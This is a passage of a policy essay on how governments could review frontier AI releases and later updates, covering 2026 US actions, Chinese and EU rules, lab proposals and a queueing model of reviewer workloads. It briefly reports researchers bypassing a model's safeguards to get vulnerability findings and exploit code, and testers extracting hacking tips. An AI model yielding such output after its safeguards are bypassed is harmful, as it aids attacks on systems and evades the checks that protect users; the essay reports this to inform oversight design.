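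In those cases, the supervisor could use a second, milder power to pause a particular change because the developer hadn't provided enough evidence to judge it, as the FDA can with a drug trial. The head of the supervisory team should be able to order a pause of a few days without anyone else's approval, with senior officials deciding whether to extend it. The developer could end the pause by supplying the evidence, so it would have a strong reason to do so quickly.

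## How governments have held back or vetted AI releases

In June 2026 the US government took one frontier model off the market and held back another before its launch. The power to stop a release would normally come from a statute, but there was no AI statute for either action. For a few weeks this worked like an approval regime, though nobody had planned it as one, and the companies involved had to guess at most of the rules.

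### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the final version cut this to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

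The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that plans to give a model to selected companies in March and to the public in May would therefore give the government access in February. This timing is sensible because misuse can begin with the first outside user. But the order doesn't mention updates, so a developer that gives a covered model another month of training can't tell whether the result counts as a new model to submit.

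The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers could also decline to take part. Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it had other ways to stop a model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations for defensive security work.

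At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its customers also had to look for hidden uses of the models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that a company might break export rules if its internal tools or AI agents automatically sent requests to a controlled model on behalf of foreign staff.

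The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. If that is right, the order withheld abilities that were already widely available. However, this is Anthropic's own account of the evidence against it, and the government hasn't published a technical case to compare it with.

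On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it was the version with more safeguards (Fortune, 2026), which makes sense if officials were relying on the short list of vetted users instead of the filters. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nineteen days after the order.

Before redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's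 safeguards), and computing power for joint research. Fortune reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but no developer could test a model against that standard.

This was close to approval of a material change, since Anthropic changed a safeguard, the government tested the change, and officials then let the model return. But nobody published an approved baseline. Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter to reduce false alarms, which could mean loosening it, and no public rule sets how much it can change the filter before it needs to ask the government.

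### GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The stated reason was security, and a source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability.

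The request had no binding legal basis, and Fortune reports that OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the roughly 20 companies taking part, which would amount to a veto over customers. OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government, which is closer to notification. OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not approval of each customer, and it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

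The restricted phase lasted about two weeks. Officials had already been previewing the model for a month, so the government was involved for about six weeks, longer than the order's 30 days. OpenAI had to change its launch schedule and customer list, but there is no public sign that it had to change the model.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Officials showed the document to selected companies at a meeting but didn't let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that those companies now rely largely on their memory of it. The White House still hadn't published the framework on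 September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Drawing on their accounts, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. One source summarized the definition as "you know what I mean". Officials from several parts of government review each model for up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use.

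Limiting employees' use is notable because most proposals for release review ignore internal deployment. Fortune reads it as possibly stopping a company's staff from using their own model while the U.S. government evaluates it. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A developer could therefore use a model internally for six months, submit it, and restrict employees' access only for the last 30 days.

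Secrecy also favors the companies that took part in the discussions, because a smaller developer close to the threshold can't prepare for a test it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

In the autumn, the administration turned toward what Trump called self-policing, and none of the steps that followed required companies to get permission for a release. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control: internal controls on models, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. After a meeting on December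 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a government task force created on October 4 has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

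### How the American process performed

A company subject to approval should be able to find out whether the rule applies to it, how long a decision can take, why the regulator refused, how to appeal, and what happens when the product changes. The table shows what the public record contains on each point.

| Test | Executive order and framework | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
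| Published threshold | No, the benchmark is classified | No | No |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days, with no published rule for what happens afterward | None | None |
| Reasons | No published duty to give them | None specific in the letter | General security concerns |
| Appeal | None published | None offered in public, so Anthropic negotiated | None, since it was a request |
| Later changes | No published rule | No published limit on loosening the new filter | No published rule |

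The companies' main problem was that they couldn't predict when the government would act or what would satisfy it. Speed was less of a problem, since nineteen days is much shorter than the time European banks waited for their reviews.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes to fix this while keeping secrecy where it matters. The US government has long published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger review and keep the test questions secret. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to a different authority and annual statistics on reviews. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law.

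She is also one of the few critics to address changes made after training. Because post-training can alter what a model can do with little compute, she would combine any compute threshold with dangerous-capability tests and a way to detect material changes. She doesn't answer the hard question of how large a change must be to count as material.

Her proposal on deadlines is more debatable. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless the government named its legal authority for extending the restriction and gave reasons. This protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also rewards developers that submit their evidence late. As with the FDA's 30-day notices, that risk is easier to accept for a hosted model than for published weights.

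### The case against pre-approval

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed mandatory review before the June order. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that AI models are information products, closer to software or speech than to drugs, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. He expects reviews to be slow, noting that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He also expects decisions to become political and American companies to be put at a disadvantage while foreign developers release similar models freely. He thinks insecure software is the deeper problem and would rather fund fixes for it and CAISI's voluntary testing.

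The speech argument covers only part of what these models do, because a model that breaks into a company's servers is acting rather than publishing. The comparison with new aircraft also has little bearing on updates, which the FAA can handle by examining the change and what it affects.

His argument about foreign models is stronger. Kimi K2.7 reportedly found the same vulnerabilities that led to Fable 5's suspension, and the American framework can't regulate it. Companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Review is therefore most useful for abilities that no freely available model has yet, where even a few weeks' delay could let hospitals and utilities fix their software before release.

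The events of June partly support his warning about politics, but they happened without a pre-approval law. Export-control powers let officials stop a release, with fewer safeguards for the company than a good statute would contain. Voluntary testing isn't protected from politics either. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Dean Ball, who coauthored the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, accepts the government's motive but criticizes its process more harshly. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he calls the executive order a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. He predicted that officials would refuse every broad release of a model as capable as Mythos until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, because officials allowed the release of both Fable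 5 and GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. But the next developer could learn little from these exceptions about how to get its own model released.

Ball's economic argument is stronger. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is six months, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of it, because a rival's next release ends the period whether or not the model launched on time. A developer can reduce the loss by letting officials test while it finishes its own work, as OpenAI did, but this is harder when the government asks for nearly finished models.

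He also argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work from large-scale use, which a restricted release prevents. This is true of filters that annoy legitimate users, but it is a weak reason to release a model that could help cause a disaster on first use. He worries that narrow access would concentrate a powerful technology among the government and large firms, a harm that a regulator focused on misuse could easily ignore.

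Yet Ball calls the security concerns serious, and De Mooy concedes that review before release is reasonable in principle. Anthropic protested against the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair statutory process. All three disagree with Castro about whether the government should have this power, and object that in June it had the power without rules.

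### Registration in China

China publishes more of its test. The standard behind its pre-launch filings, TC260-003, issued in 2024, lists 31 risks. Companies ask the model at least 1,000 sampled questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Developers can run these tests before applying, which they can't do with the NSA's benchmark. But the risks mostly concern what the service says, such as subversive or discriminatory content, so a good score is weak evidence about cyberattack risk.

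Three rules apply when a registered service changes:

- Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the 2023 rules on generative AI apply to these services, a company has ten working days after its filed information changes to update the filing.
- Rules from 2018 require a new security assessment, submitted beforehand, if new technology significantly changes a service's power to influence opinion or mobilize people.
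- TC260-003 tells companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update to the model.

The first is notification after the fact, and the last is self-assessment. The 2018 rule comes closest to a change trigger for an approval regime, but it measures political influence, so a chatbot could become far better at breaking into computers without triggering it. None of the rules sets a numerical threshold for "significant" or "important", so a Chinese developer mostly judges later versions itself.

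The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to accept a complete algorithm filing or explain why they won't accept an incomplete one. The separate review of generative models is less formal, so developers can't count on the same deadline there.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU does not review AI models before release, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and act against it after it reaches the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

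This power is roughly as broad as the June directive, but it comes with procedures the directive lacked. The Commission must state its grounds and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip this response period in an emergency. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

The Commission can use this power on a model at any time, so it can act against a dangerous update without first proving that the update was material. But it has to find out about the update, and some harm may occur before it does.

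Article 93 also lets a company offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. This would have helped with Fable 5. If Anthropic had committed to a filter that blocks 99% of attempts to use the Amazon technique, that figure would have become part of a written, and possibly public, baseline. Anthropic could still have adjusted the filter as long as it met the figure, but dropping below it would have broken the commitment.

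### Two plans from the heads of laboratories

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American securities brokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The AI body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Laboratories would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all models, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

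The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed Hassabis's proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to TechCentral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency modeled on the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Amodei's version would make it clearer who is responsible when a release is refused. Hassabis's version might recruit experts faster, but its funding creates a conflict of interest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare it to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated. They propose using only neutral, non-industry money to write the standards and limiting industry money to shared testing tools.

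Published accounts of both plans do not cover when an updated model would need a new decision. TechCentral expects Hassabis's body to handle flaws found after release through a managed patching process, which would cover repairs but not new abilities. Amodei's agency could borrow the FAA's rules for changed aircraft, but the accounts mention only its power to block.

FINRA requires brokers to get its approval before expanding in certain material ways, such as dealing in securities on their own account for the first time. A safe harbor allows modest growth without an application. A firm can generally add ten salespeople or 30% within a year, whichever is greater, so a firm with 40 can add 12. The yearly cap stops firms from growing without limit through small additions. An AI body could similarly list changes that always need approval and set a yearly allowance for the rest.

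Nguyen and colleagues would go further and have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version, because one-time certification fails for systems that keep changing. This would suit monthly updates, but the body would still have to test important versions because the same training procedure can give different results.

Neither plan would by itself remove the government's export-control powers, so a developer could pass every test, release an approved update, and still receive another export-control letter. If Congress creates a regulator for AI releases, it should also say when officials can bypass that regulator and require them to give reasons when they do.

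## One training run under five designs

A regulator with power over AI releases would spend much of its time on updates to models it had already approved. This section applies five sets of rules to one hypothetical update of this kind.

A developer has an approved model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The developer wants to train it for another 60 days with reinforcement learning, mainly on programming tasks, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20% of the original compute. It expects the run to improve the model's cyber skills. The approved version solves 20 of a standard set of 200 cyberattack tasks. The developer forecasts that the model will solve 40, give or take ten, at a checkpoint on day 30 and 60 at the end of the run, but the model solves 70 at the checkpoint.

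The European Commission's one-third test would not cover this run, even if an outside company carried it out. A capability trigger would apply to it because the developer expects the score to triple.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | When training can start | What happens after the day-30 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's staff | Their own forecast and written evaluation | The day they conclude that they don't need permission | The developer reconsiders its evaluation and chooses whether to stop |
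| Advance plan | The regulator, once, when it approves the plan | The limits and pass marks in the plan | Immediately, if the plan covers the run | The developer can't release this version, but stops training only if the plan says so |
| Prior approval | The regulator | The application, including the forecast and security measures | When the regulator says yes | The permission still holds, unless it set a limit on the score |
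| Staged permit | The regulator, before the run and again on day 30 | First the forecast, then the checkpoint's scores | When the regulator says yes to the first stage | Training waits until the regulator agrees to the second stage |
| Continuous supervision | The developer, unless the supervisor objects | Meetings, internal documents and test results as they appear | When the developer is ready, if the supervisor hasn't objected | The supervisor sees the score within days and can order a pause |

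### Why the forecast matters

A surprise like this is plausible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks these models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold increase over a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies a 5.9-fold increase. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. A developer forecasting one run on its own model should be more accurate than these estimates were, but it will sometimes be wrong.

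The checkpoint score could also be too low. AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable, and says that without the cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. If the developer's test has a similar cap, an attacker with a larger token budget might be able to do more with the model than the 70 solved tasks suggest.

### Before and after day 30

Under self-assessment, a developer that answered the adapted nuclear questions honestly would have to refer this run to the regulator, because it expects the model to succeed at attacks it previously failed. The developer could avoid referral by arguing that its filters and monitors will offset the extra skill, and the regulator might not see this argument until long after the run ended. By day 30 the developer has used half the compute, which makes it harder to conclude that it should have referred the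 run.

The specimen plan for monthly updates caps all updates together at 6% of the original compute, so it would exclude this run. A broader plan could allow 20%, but it would have to raise the pass mark from 25 cyberattack tasks to about 60. The regulator would then be approving the extra skill before anyone had seen it. The specimen plan also applies its tests before the model is used outside the test environment. A bad checkpoint would therefore block a release without interrupting training, so a plan for a run like this needs its own rule for when to stop training.

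With prior approval, the regulator can refuse the run on day zero, but an approval without conditions still applies on day 30, however much the model has changed. The ECB's faster route for banks, which allows a change before the detailed review, wouldn't help much. The main interim limit during training is containment, so the regulator would still have to approve the test environment first.

Under a staged permit along the lines of *Certified Safe*, the developer has to revise its forecast for day 60 and strengthen its security before it asks to continue, because the score of 70 is outside the forecast range of 30 to 50. If testing and review take 20 days, the 60-day run takes 80 days.

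A supervisor could reach the same result faster because it would have known about the run since the planning stage. But if it took three weeks to decide on a pause, the developer would have completed 70% of the remaining training by then.

The staged permit seems best for this run. The forecast is the weakest part of the evidence, and only the staged permit automatically stops the run once better evidence exists so that someone outside the company can make a decision. Supervision would be nearly as good if the supervisor could pause the run on the day the score arrived.

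Anthropic has set itself a hold point at a later stage. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A regulator could use that time to review the model, although 14 days is short for the office described next.

### How long the applications would wait

Suppose five developers make 40 changes each a year and one change in ten is material. The regulator then gets 20 applications a year. It has one review team, which can finish 24. If λ is the number of applications a year and μ the number the team can finish, the average time from application to decision is

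W = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1 / (24 − 20) = 0.25 years

or three months. At 23 applications it is a full year, so 15% more applications make the process four times as long. The team's average case takes only 15 days of work (a twenty-fourth of a year). For the other 76 of the 91 days, the application sits in the queue.

The formula comes from the simplest standard model of a queue, and it assumes that:

- applications arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate;
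- review times also vary at random, following an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quicker than average and a few take much longer;
- one team handles one case at a time, in order of arrival, and nobody withdraws;
- the team can finish more cases than it receives, and the office has existed long enough for the queue to settle.

Some of these assumptions are pessimistic. If every review took exactly 15 days, the average time would fall from 91 days to 53. A new office would also start without a backlog, and at 23 applications a year the queue would take many years to grow to its long-run average. The assumption of independent arrivals is optimistic, because developers race each other and may apply at about the same time, or pause together and then all resume.

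The hypothetical three-month queue would be a significant setback for a developer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei called a six-week training delay at Anthropic, half as long as the queue, "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The regulator's workload also differs between designs. If each of the five developers had a yearly plan that replaced two of its four applications, the regulator would receive ten fewer applications but have five plans to review. Its caseload would fall from 20 to 15, and the average time would fall to 41 days. A plan that replaced only one application would not reduce the workload if it took as long to review as an ordinary case.

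Staged permits add work. Suppose every material change had one hold point, and judging the new evidence took a quarter as much effort as a full review. The team would have the equivalent of 25 full reviews a year, more than it can finish, so the backlog would keep growing. If only the four riskiest changes had hold points, the load would be equivalent to about 21 full reviews and the average time would be about four months.

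Continuous supervision removes most of this queue but needs far more people. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing level, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors.

### Hazardous changes that nobody flags

So far the example assumes that developers classify their changes correctly. Suppose instead that four of the 200 changes are hazardous and developers flag 80% of those as material. On average, 3.2 hazardous changes a year reach the regulator and 0.8 don't. The chance that at least one escapes review in a given year is

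1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

if the developers' mistakes are independent. The 80% is invented, but it may not be too pessimistic. In Zhu's study, companies' accounts of their policy revisions omitted 30% of the material changes.

The regulator could inspect a random 10% of the 180 changes that developers didn't flag. Inspectors would find an average of 0.08 hazardous changes a year in those 18 inspections, or one every 12 or 13 years. Even that rate assumes that inspectors recognize the hazards in the changes they review, which they failed to do at San Onofre.

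Inspectors would do better by choosing changes that look risky. Suppose 36 of the 180 affect cyber skills, tools, permissions or safeguards, and these contain three-quarters of the unflagged hazards. If all 18 inspections went to that group, they would cover half of it and find

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3

a year, almost four times as many for the same effort. The gain depends entirely on the regulator knowing where to look. If the group contained only a fifth of the hazards, which is its share of the changes, inspecting it would work no better than choosing at random. Developers could also learn which descriptions attract inspectors, so the regulator should keep some inspections random.

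The alternative is to widen the trigger so that developers have to flag more changes. In the table, a slightly wider trigger raises the share of hazardous changes they flag to an assumed 85%, and one twice as wide raises it to an assumed 95%. Random inspections cover 10% of the remaining changes.

| Approach | Applications a year | Average time to a decision | Hazardous changes unflagged | Found by inspection |
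|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger, random inspection | 20 | 3 months | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Original trigger, risk-based inspection | 20 | 3 months | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Slightly wider trigger, random inspection | 23 | 12 months | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Trigger twice as wide, random inspection | 40 | None, since the backlog keeps growing | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With 40 applications, the team falls behind by 16 cases a year. After three years the backlog would be 48 cases, or two years of work.

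The slightly wider trigger sends an extra 0.2 hazardous changes a year to the regulator, while better inspection finds an extra 0.22 without lengthening the queue. But inspectors usually find a change after it has taken effect, which is too late for a change such as publishing a model's weights.

A longer queue also gives developers a reason to flag fewer changes. If a year's wait led them to flag only 75% of hazardous changes, one a year would go unflagged, more than the 0.8 under the original trigger. Widening a trigger without hiring more reviewers could therefore make the public less safe.

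Requiring notice of 40 changes and permission for only the riskiest would avoid most of this, but someone would still have to read the notices. If the review team spent a day on each one, the notices would take about 16% of its working year and reduce its capacity from 24 reviews to about 20, the number of applications it already gets. Other staff should therefore do the screening.

### How real workloads compare

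Public launches give some idea of how often a developer might apply. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, and by the end of September it had released GPT-6 Astra and canceled the version after that. A new flagship every two or three months would mean four to six a year, while the example assumes four material changes per developer. At six each, five developers would file 30 applications a year, and the single team couldn't keep up. One company's launches over one summer are a weak basis for a forecast. They also leave out new tools, filters and permissions, which may arrive without a new version name. There seems to be no public count of those, so the figure of 40 changes a year remains a guess.

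Changes may also become more frequent. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. The faster improvement could come from larger changes rather than more of them, but if the number of changes doubled, the regulator would face 40 applications even with the original trigger.

AISI's record suggests that 24 full reviews a year is ambitious for one team. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 models over two years, or about 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A team with that capacity would fall five cases further behind each year if it received the original 20 applications. The comparison is rough, because AISI also does research and doesn't have to reach a legal decision about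 any model.

Individual tests can be much faster. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's testers getting hacking tips from a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. Finding one way past a safeguard can justify refusing approval, but a regulator has to look for all the others before it approves a system.

The same article puts the staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy and operations teams separately, so the total may be higher. A staff of that size would be just about enough to supervise five developers at the Federal Reserve's level, if they did nothing else.

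The American center, CAISI, is much smaller. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, so CAISI may have around 30 people. Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader as of November.

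The EU's staffing figures depend on which units they include. The whole AI Office has between 125 and 140 people, but its units also work on robotics, health and promoting innovation. The part that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, describes a Commission reply to the European Parliament that puts the safety unit at more than 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

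These offices are already busy with work other than approval. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that by early October the EU had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity. The EU had also taken months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing. Even AISI can't count on access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Reviewers can't begin a timed review without the model, so an approval law should let them treat an application as incomplete until the developer provides access.

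In the invented office, a second team with the same capacity would cut the average time for 20 applications from 91 days to about 18. Even with the trigger twice as wide, two teams would average about 50 days. But testers are hard to recruit. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that model testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested bringing them in for limited tours of duty. The bill then before the House would give the center $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million.
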